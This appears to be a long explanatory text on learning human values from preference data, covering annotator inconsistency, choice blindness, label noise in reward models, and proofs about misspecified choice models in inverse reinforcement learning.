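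Converse called an answer from someone who holds no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they interviewed gave an opinion on a fictitious Public Affairs Act.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that vague questions would produce the pattern Converse found. If everyone has a fixed opinion and each answer adds a random error to it, the answers will correlate weakly however close together the interviews are. After correcting for such errors, Achen found that opinions were much more stable than the raw answers. The Boltzmann model similarly assumes that people have fixed preferences and choose with some random error.

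### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a finding that random error does not explain. They asked participants to choose between the two gambles in each of several pairs and, separately, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. In one pair, the safer gamble had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average.

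Of 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Most never made the opposite reversal, although random errors would have produced both kinds. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most such reversals to the prices. Because a price is a sum of money, being asked for one draws people's attention to the riskier gamble's $16 prize, and they overprice that gamble. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences. A system that learned from the choices would score the safer gamble higher, but one that learned from the prices would score it lower.

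Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. A person may express the same preference every time they are asked the same question, but a different one when asked another question about the same options.

Developers create a similar difference when they collect some judgments as ratings of single answers and others as rankings of two answers side by side. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports systematic disagreement between the two methods. In one example, the annotators who ranked two answers chose the second because it was dense with information and found the first dull, but the ratings did not show the same preference. Annotators who ranked answers also wrote longer and more detailed explanations of how the answers differed. The two methods agreed on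 short answers when one was correct and the other was not. Three annotators judged each item in each format, so some of the mismatches may be due to who answered rather than to the method.

### One answer, two scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether annotators' responses are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They searched PRISM, whose participants score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale, for cases where one annotator had scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, more than once. They found 44 pairs of scores that differed by at least 15 points and sorted them into four kinds.

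| Kind of response | What it means | Example, with one annotator's scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference to report | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
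| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread the answer or misunderstood the task | An answer that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The annotator has a real view that is still wavering | An answer agreeing with a political opinion: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The scores in these 44 pairs differ by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs do not show how common such differences are, because they left out every case in which the two scores were close. The pairs are also not all independent, because three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

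Much of the result also depends on the coding rules. Ghafouri and colleagues generally called a case a non-attitude if they could not think of a reasonable preference that would explain the scores. They classified all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 pairs that involved opinions, values or set tasks.

The greeting's three scores may have a more ordinary explanation. PRISM shows participants several models' answers to their opening message together, so the same greeting might score 100 next to weak answers and 50 next to a better one. Or the annotator may not have cared about greetings and put the slider anywhere. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation because inconsistencies vary with content and wording and persist among annotators who pass attention checks. But a generally attentive annotator can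 still be careless about a greeting. In either case, the three scores contain almost no information about what the person values.

The paper's overall rate for PRISM is harder to interpret. One annotator judged near-identical prompts in 683 pairs, and in 136 of these (19.9%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. But the two answers were identical in only 65 of the 136. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring different answers, and one may have been better. A robustness check with a much larger pool of similar prompts gives a rate of 54.9%. That pool probably includes many pairs of different answers to one prompt, so the higher rate is not evidence that people contradict themselves more than half the time.

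### The same request in other words

For the second dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of requests with similar meanings and judged three of those pairs to differ only in wording.

| Subject of the two requests | Average scores | Annotators whose scores were within 15 points | Annotators whose scores were over 30 points apart |
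|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

A common defence of current practice is that inconsistencies average out over many annotators. They did for the requests about the app. More than a fifth of annotators gave the two versions very different scores, but the increases and decreases nearly cancelled, so the averages are almost the same. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove that difference. The results for the harmless questions about Goldman Sachs support another defence, that people are consistent when the case is clear.

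Even the two reactor requests may not seem equivalent to a lay reader. The first is for ways to increase reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the second is for ways to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator who knows little about reactors might think maximising power is a legitimate goal. One annotator gave the first request 100 and the second 0, which could reflect a misunderstanding of the physics rather than an unstable view about harm.

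Across all seven pairs of requests, the overall inconsistency rate for PluriHarms is 35.7%, meaning that an annotator's two scores were at least 15 points apart in 240 of 673 cases. In 106 of those 240, the annotator gave the higher score to the request that Ghafouri and colleagues judged more harmful, such as one for pupils' personal details rather than one about how a school records grades. Their closer analysis treats these 106 cases as consistent and finds strong inconsistency in 11.6% of the 673 cases, which is a better estimate of how often annotators contradicted themselves.

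### Do inconsistent annotators change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. Here they measure inconsistency without repeated or reworded requests. They divide the variance of an annotator's scores for all the requests on a theme, such as privacy, by the average variance of randomly chosen sets of the same person's scores. A low ratio means the person gives similar scores to everything on the theme. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and serious requests, so a person who distinguishes carefully between them can get a higher ratio than one who scores every privacy request 80.

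Annotators with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues infer from this that annotators with unstable judgments are also more permissive. The difference could equally arise because people who regard nearly everything on a theme as harmful give scores that are both high and similar.

The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and labelled a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. According to the paper's appendix, 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

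Small panels also disagree about borderline requests, which Li and colleagues over-sampled on purpose. If 55% of all annotators score a request above 50, a random panel of five will give it the opposite label 41% of the time. The label flips are therefore weak evidence that inconsistent annotators distort the labels. Li and colleagues also found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to each annotator, which would not work if people's ratings had no stable pattern.

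### When someone swaps the chosen answer

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

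In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. For four of each worker's pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one the worker had selected, and asked for a reason. Workers pointed out the error in 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

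AI raters sorted the written reasons by which answer they described, and Wu checked the results. In 42 cases (21%), the reason described the swapped answer. One worker praised the swapped answer for specific and accurate information, although it contained errors that the worker's original choice did not. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reason described the answer the worker had originally chosen. Another 71 reasons (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it.", were too vague to match to either answer.

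The 42 cases show that people can fluently justify a choice they did not make, so a plausible written reason is poor evidence that an annotator had that reason when choosing. But the experiment does not show that 91% of the original choices were arbitrary. The workers made those choices before the swap, with both answers in front of them. To report the swap, they had to remember an answer that was no longer on the screen, trust their memory over the website, and say so. A worker with a good reason for the original choice could fail at any of these steps.

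The 69 reasons that matched the original answer suggest that many workers remembered something about why they had chosen it. Some workers also noticed more than they reported at the time, since nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu would have had to ask the workers to make their choices again to find out how many were arbitrary.

Choice blindness is relevant to annotation because an annotator's own account of a choice can change what they prefer. In later work on faces, Johansson and colleagues found that people who were led to believe they had chosen a face were more likely to choose it the next time. Ordinary annotation sites do not swap annotators' answers, so choice blindness alone does not put wrong labels into a dataset.

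### How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF after flipping some of its 160,800 training labels at random. For a network with 86 million parameters, flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. For a network with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy fell only slightly; for the smaller network, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%.

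The Bradley-Terry formula shows why random label errors can leave a model's accuracy unchanged. If 90% of annotators prefer answer A, the gap between the two answers' scores settles at ln(90/10), or 2.2. If a fifth of the labels then flip at random, the share for A falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, and the gap falls to 1.05. Answer A still has the higher score, so accuracy does not change. The best argument for averaging is that, with enough labels, random errors weaken a preference but don't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

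In practice the number of labels is limited, and some preferences do reverse. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller network disagreed on 20% of the test pairs with the same network trained on the original labels. Its scores also correlated more strongly with answer length. Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored their picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. But even those models scored their own picks higher as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

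Which labels are wrong matters more than how many are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost vanished, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu links the first case to choice blindness, arguing that people are most easily misled about close calls. However, annotators who guess on close calls will get only about half of them wrong. Reversing every close call is more like the effect of a bias that all the annotators share, such as favoring confident wording whenever the choice is difficult, and averaging their labels cannot remove such a bias.

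### Asking again three days later

The most direct evidence on stability comes from asking annotators to repeat their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the answers drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%.

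Converse and Achen would read this number differently. On Achen's account, if each participant has a fixed favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time, they will agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). On Converse's, if participants have firm preferences in 36% of the pairs and toss a coin for the rest, the rate is also 68% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). Asking a third time would not distinguish the accounts, because both predict three matching answers 52% of the time. For four matching answers, the predictions are 41% and 44%, which are still hard to tell apart.

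The strength of a stated preference may be a more useful clue to whether someone will repeat a choice. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better". The Boltzmann model predicts a difference in this direction, but with only 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones, a gap this large could easily arise by chance.

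Other studies repeated judgments that were not about preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked annotators how similar two texts were, then asked again after a delay with the texts in the opposite order. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) had evaluators answer five of their questions twice. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had annotators score how much each section of a research article contributed.

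| Study | Judgment | Repeats | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two answers the person prefers | 75 comparisons | Same answer preferred in 68% |
| Qiu and colleagues | How similar two texts are, from 1 to 5 | Three sets of 24 ratings | Same score in 16, 18 and 19 of 24; the rest one point apart |
| *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* | Quality of an AI system's answers | 5 questions | Same score in 82% |
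| *From Citations to Contributions* | Contribution of each section of an article | 50 articles | Rank correlation of 0.89 |

The measures are not strictly comparable, because moving one point on a five-point scale is a smaller change than switching from one answer to the other. Still, annotators seem to be fairly consistent when they judge a defined property of a text, so the instability in the preference study is unlikely to come from a general inability to repeat a judgment. *From Citations to Contributions* reports that an AI annotator repeated its scores even more closely than people did, but warns that this does not make those scores more accurate.

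### Choices made to teach a machine

People's answers can also depend on what they think the answers are for. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. In each experiment, the researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI system.

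*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) found that people who believed they were training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers, even though refusing cost them money. They did so even when they would never encounter the AI themselves. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) confirmed the effect in five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university.

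The Boltzmann model could explain these participants' refusals during training as a change in their options rather than their values. Refusing $1 now also made the AI fairer, which a participant might value for other people's sake. That doesn't explain why those who had trained the AI still refused unfair offers more often when they played again and learned that their choices would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to habit. A value-learning system that observed only the second session would infer a greater dislike of unfairness than the same people would have shown if they had not trained the AI.

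It is less clear why people change their behaviour. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, set up a version of the experiment in which accepting unfair offers would earn participants more money both immediately and later. Participants still refused them, which suggests that they were reacting intuitively rather than planning to shape the AI. WashU's earlier account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, notes that the researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

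Paid annotators always know that their judgments may train an AI, so the effect of knowing this does not make their labels inconsistent with one another. The effect matters when developers combine those labels with the behaviour of ordinary users, or assume that annotators choose for an AI as they would for themselves. The experiments tested choices about small sums of money rather than chatbot answers, and no one has shown how large the effect is when people compare texts.

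### What it would cost to check

Ghafouri and colleagues propose three levels of checking, depending on how important the data are.

| Level | What developers add | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between | 5–10% |
| Targeted | Also prepare reworded versions of 10–15% of items | 15–25% |
| Research-grade | Repeat 20–30% of items after one or two weeks, show each annotator both wordings, compare groups of annotators and interview 10–20 of them | 50% or more |

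In the paper's example, five annotators judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, for a total of $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments for just $250, but this works only for annotators who judge many items. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, and at a rate of 5% an annotator has to judge 300 items to reach 15. Even with 20 repeats, an annotator whose true consistency is 68% could easily score anywhere from 58% to 78%.

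Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a skilled writer could prepare 1,000 pairs of equivalent wordings in two to four hours. That estimate seems too low, because it allows at most 14 seconds per pair, and the reactor example shows how hard it can be to decide whether two requests are equivalent.

Some researchers would prefer to improve the model of noise. A developer could give each annotator a separate β or add a term for each item. A non-attitude would appear as a β near zero, and an effect of wording as a number added to a score. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could fit the inconsistencies, but argue that different causes need different remedies. They think developers should discard non-attitudes, ask a better question when wording changes the answer, and keep real disagreements. Both approaches need the same data, because a model can estimate the effect of wording only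 if annotators have judged the same item in more than one wording.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent annotators produces better reward models. Filtering can also remove a lot of data, and a model trained only on strong preferences learns little about close calls. After the repeat test, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 821 judgments that had passed its quality checks.

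Repeating or rewording questions will also not reveal when annotators understand a question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can give the same answers every time, and the reward model will learn a mixture of the two meanings. Developers can reduce this problem by asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, or by interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions.

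## How far does a wrong model of choice distort the values inferred?

A choice model can describe people badly and still lead a system to the right values. For instance, flipping a fifth of the labels at random shrinks the gap between two answers' scores, but the better answer still scores higher. Other mistakes can make a system learn the opposite of what someone wants. Most research on the question concerns learning from actions and relies on proofs and simulations, where researchers know the true reward function.

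### What the Boltzmann model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which mistakes in the choice model are harmless in principle. It assumes that the learner has unlimited data and so knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation. The learner then finds a reward function that would produce those frequencies under its choice model. The model is robust to a mistake if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one, meaning that both have the same best policies or, under a stricter definition, that both rank all policies in the same order.

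A wrong value of β is the mildest mistake. With unlimited data, it multiplies every inferred reward by the same constant, so the ranking of all policies stays correct. With only a few demonstrations, as in the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, a poor guess at β can still do harm.

If the person's errors do not follow the Boltzmann formula, the learner can get the full ranking of options wrong. It will still identify the best policies as long as, in every situation, the person has some chance of taking each action and takes the best one more often than any other. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and someone picks them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. With β at 1, the learner scores the first option 0.92 above the second, and the third 0.41 above the second. A robot acting on these scores will correctly choose the first option when it is available, but will choose the worst option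 when only the other two are left.

By contrast, a model that assumes perfect optimality treats everything the person does as the best thing to do, so it would rate all three options as equally good. Skalse and Abate prove that this model is not robust to any mistake, even by the weaker standard.

The Boltzmann model can therefore handle almost any kind of noise. But the guarantee no longer holds when habit or temptation leads a person to usually choose the wrong action, as with the commuter who kept taking the longer route, or Alice at the door of the doughnut shop.

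### Small mistakes with large effects

The 2023 analysis only classifies two reward functions as equivalent or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. In the earlier paper, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function. They prove in the 2024 paper that this is not guaranteed, however close the discount factor is.

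A discount factor of 0.9 means that a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a town, for a reward of 1, or take a detour. One reward function gives the detour a reward of 0, and another gives it −90 at the first step and 100 at the next. A traveller with a discount factor of 0.9 values the detour at 0 under both functions, since −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0, and so goes straight to the town under either. At 0.95, the detour is worth 5 under the second function, so the traveller takes it.

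Suppose the second reward function is the true one, the traveller's discount factor is 0.9, and the learner assumes 0.95. The first reward function fits the traveller's behaviour perfectly, so the learner may choose it and conclude that the direct route is best. But at 0.95, the true rewards favour the detour. If the payments are ten times as large, the true rewards favour the detour even at a discount factor of 0.902.

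Mistakes about how the world works have similar effects. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which someone who steps right is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. The average reward for stepping right is 1 if all three moves have a reward of 1, and also if moving straight right has a reward of −1 and each diagonal has a reward of 2, so a person on the slippery floor would behave the same way in both cases. A learner that thinks the floor is dry can't tell whether the person likes or dislikes moving straight right.

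A tiny change in observed behaviour can reverse the inferred values. If someone's β is so low that they pick their favourite of two options 50.25% of the time, a shift of half a percentage point makes the other option look like the favourite. Ignoring reward functions with very small rewards does not solve the problem, because a function with large rewards may consist mostly of rewards that cancel out, like the 90 and 100 above.

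These are worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. Many such pairs involve preferences that few people have, such as wanting to slip diagonally. A designer could exclude such reward functions in advance, as Skalse and Abate suggest, but would have to be sure that the true one was not among them, which the observed behaviour cannot establish.

### When the error stays in proportion

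Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they too begin with a bad case. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a learner tries to infer whether they prefer high or low numbers. The learner sees only one choice, 1, and infers that they prefer high numbers. In fact the person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, the learner's model of the person's behaviour is almost exactly right overall, yet the preference it infers is the opposite of the true one.

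Hong and colleagues prove that such a case exists for any dataset when actions vary continuously. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the quirk must coincide exactly with the recorded actions, and the person would rarely choose from such a small interval.

They then give a condition that keeps the error in proportion. Suppose that as the reward parameters move away from those that fit best, the log loss rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance. Let D be the choice model's own error, meaning the amount by which its log loss, given the true parameters, exceeds that of a perfect model of the person. With unlimited data, the best-fitting parameters cannot beat a perfect model, so their log loss is at most D below that of the true parameters. It follows that

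squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

Halving D then halves the limit on the squared error. For a single Bradley-Terry gap, the curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of one of the two choices, so c depends on how lopsided the choices can be. If no split is more lopsided than 90 to 10, c is 0.09, and with an excess log loss of 0.01 the gap can be wrong by at most 0.47. If splits can reach 99 to 1, that limit rises to 1.42. So a very small loss in predictive accuracy can accompany a substantial error in the score.

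The condition can fail when people plan ahead. Hong and colleagues give an example in which going up is the best move when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that the paper mostly leaves the condition unexamined and assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to comparing reward functions by squared distance, because two functions with tiny rewards can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

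The two groups disagree most clearly about discounting. Hong and colleagues prove that the choice model's error is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can severely distort the inferred rewards. Both proofs can be right because they allow different reward functions. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner had to infer only one number, such as the value of reaching a goal, so the reward function could not include large rewards that cancel out. The proportional bound is also very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows an excess log loss of up to about 670, while random guessing among five actions has a log loss of only 1.6.

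The simulations are more informative than the bound. In grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident about their control. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated people who misjudged the controls or were still learning. In each case, when the errors in the choice model were small, so were the errors in the inferred reward.

They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate these players, then gave the learner a series of choice models that mixed near-perfect play with more and more of the network's play. The inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. Improvement was easy to achieve here because each model was closer than the last to the policy that produced the data. Correcting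 one bias in a choice model while leaving another in place would not necessarily improve the inference.

### When the wrong model is worse than none

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared how much a bias hinders the inference of values with how much misreading that bias does. They simulated people because experimenters cannot assign biases to real people and would have to trust them to report their own reward functions without bias. They started from a formula for perfect planning, in which the value of a situation is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the situation that action leads to. They then changed one part of the formula at a time to produce eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and random error.

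A learner that knew the bias often learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. In 20 small random environments, this was true of every bias except one modelled on prospect theory, given enough data. The comparison used each bias at its most favourable strength, so it does not show that biases usually help.

This is because rational people with different values may all act the same way. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all of them. The learner's log loss was 1.38, almost the same as from guessing at random among the four (1.39). A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and the log loss fell to 0.69.

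Chan and colleagues also use a 5-by-5 sheet of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth from 0 to 4. Suppose the far reward is worth 4 and the near one 1, and the person looks only four steps ahead, too few to see the far reward. A rational person would go to the far reward whether the near one was worth 1 or nothing, so their walk would not distinguish the two cases. The short-sighted person goes to the near reward only if it is worth something. A learner that accounts for the short-sightedness can therefore infer from one walk whether the near reward is worth 1 or nothing.

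A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will instead infer that the near reward is probably worth at least as much as the far one. The learner starts with 25 equally likely pairs of values, and the table shows the probability it ends up giving to the true pair. For simplicity, the calculation ignores slipping and discounting and sets β to 1.

| What the learner assumes | After one walk to the near reward | After three |
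|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores the walks) | 4% | 4% |
| The person sees four steps ahead | 5% | 5% |
| Boltzmann choice between the two rewards | 0.4% | 0.0015% |

The Boltzmann learner gets worse with more data because it treats each walk as new evidence for the same false conclusion. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice harmed inference far more than the biases did, and sometimes made the learner's inferences worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. They fixed β at 10, which makes the learner very confident, so a lower value would probably have done less harm.

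A learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness helped, such as a steep discount rate for someone who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps. But each simulated person had only one bias, unlike real people, who have several.

### Options the person never considered

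The short-sighted person on the ice never saw the far reward, so they did not reject it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, separately study mistakes about which options a person considered. In their example, a shop sells a large, cheap bag of peanuts in dull packaging and a smaller, expensive one in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy bag and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If it knew that they had seen only one bag, it would infer nothing from the purchase.

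Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in grid worlds with patches of lava, where a person demonstrates a path and a robot infers from it what the person wants. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned, on average, than one that knew which paths the person had considered. A negative number means the mistake helped.

| Did the person consider the best path? | The robot's list of paths, compared with the person's | Average reward lost |
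|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.23 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other exactly. If the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average over both cases is zero. The median loss was also zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

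Such disasters happen when the person chooses the better of two bad options and the robot's list of options omits the worse one. Suppose someone can think of only two paths, both long and covered in lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's list omits the other path but includes several short, safe ones, the person seems to have chosen the worst path available, and the robot infers that they want to spend as long as possible in lava.

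Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, since a list that includes all the person's options rules out the worst case. This advice would not have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's list was already too long. Long lists of paths also contain many near-duplicates, which distort the Boltzmann model in a different way. The lists in these experiments were mostly random, so the averages are weak evidence of how often real oversights are harmful. In one test with a more natural bias, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot's list had one extra path, which avoided the lava but stopped short of the goal, and including it caused a loss of 0.67.

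### Opposite values, same behaviour

A learner might try to avoid all these mistakes by inferring the person's biases and values together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never separate the two. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes every bias. The learner sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function there is a planner that would produce that same behaviour.

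Suppose someone always drinks tea and never coffee.

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea more than coffee | Always takes the better option |
| Coffee more than tea | Always takes the worse option |
| Neither | Takes tea regardless of what they want |

All three explanations fit perfectly. The Boltzmann formula has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both β and the rewards changes nothing: exp(−β × −r) = exp(β × r). Watching the person in more situations does not help, since the argument already assumes that the learner knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking them does not help either, because an answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against their own interests might also misreport those interests.

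The ambiguity matters if a machine will act on what it infers. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, show that whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

When theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward function together determine the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The bad explanations come close to this minimum. The explanation "takes tea regardless" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, as does a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. A sensible explanation needs extra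 information to specify which actions are mistakes. The explanation with opposite values is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs.

The argument about simplicity is not fully rigorous, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would do this. A designer can still assume that people mostly pursue what they want, as nearly every system does by making β positive, but their conclusion means that this assumption has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

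### Ways to break the tie

One reply is to observe people in tasks where the learner already knows what they want. If someone wants to win at chess and usually makes good moves, they are not choosing the worst option on purpose, and their mistakes show how they plan. The learner can then use this to interpret their behaviour in other tasks.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the biases of simulated people, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, from their behaviour. Their neural network took a map and a reward function and output a policy. They first trained it on tasks with known rewards until it reproduced the simulated person's behaviour, biases included. Then, for each new task, they held the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the network's output matched what the person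 did. A second method used no known rewards but assumed the person was close to optimal, and so kept the network's planning close to optimal too.

Learning the biases gave some benefit over assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit, even when some rewards were known. A slightly wrong model with exact planning did better. The result reflects the planning networks of 2019, so it does not show that learning biases is impossible. The first method also requires people to plan the same way across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task.

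Another reply is to take the biases from psychology, but this works only if the designer picks the right one. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works through several nights and misses the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, which would explain the delay. A system that assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

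Some researchers hope to derive people's biases from the limits of the brain, treating apparent errors as the best use of scarce computation in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely hard in practice and would assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

Each reply combines something researchers can check with something they must assume. Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption normative if observation alone cannot establish it.

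| Assumption | Empirical part | Normative part |
|---|---|---|
| People in an experiment want the points | Whether their choices change when the points do | That pursuing the points is a sign of wanting them |
| People plan in the same way in similar tasks | Whether a planner fitted to some tasks predicts behaviour in others | That the rewards used to fit and test it are the right ones |
| People are close to optimal | How regular their behaviour is | That what they usually do is good for them |
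| People underestimate how long work takes | Whether they finish later than they predicted | That they wanted to finish on time |

The normative parts are mostly uncontroversial, and few people would doubt that the student wanted to meet the deadline. Armstrong and Mindermann propose building such assumptions into the learner. They observe that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share these assumptions. People agree less when the behaviour is mixed, and observers split almost evenly over the three walks to the café and the doughnut shop.

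## Do people's choices show what they want on reflection?

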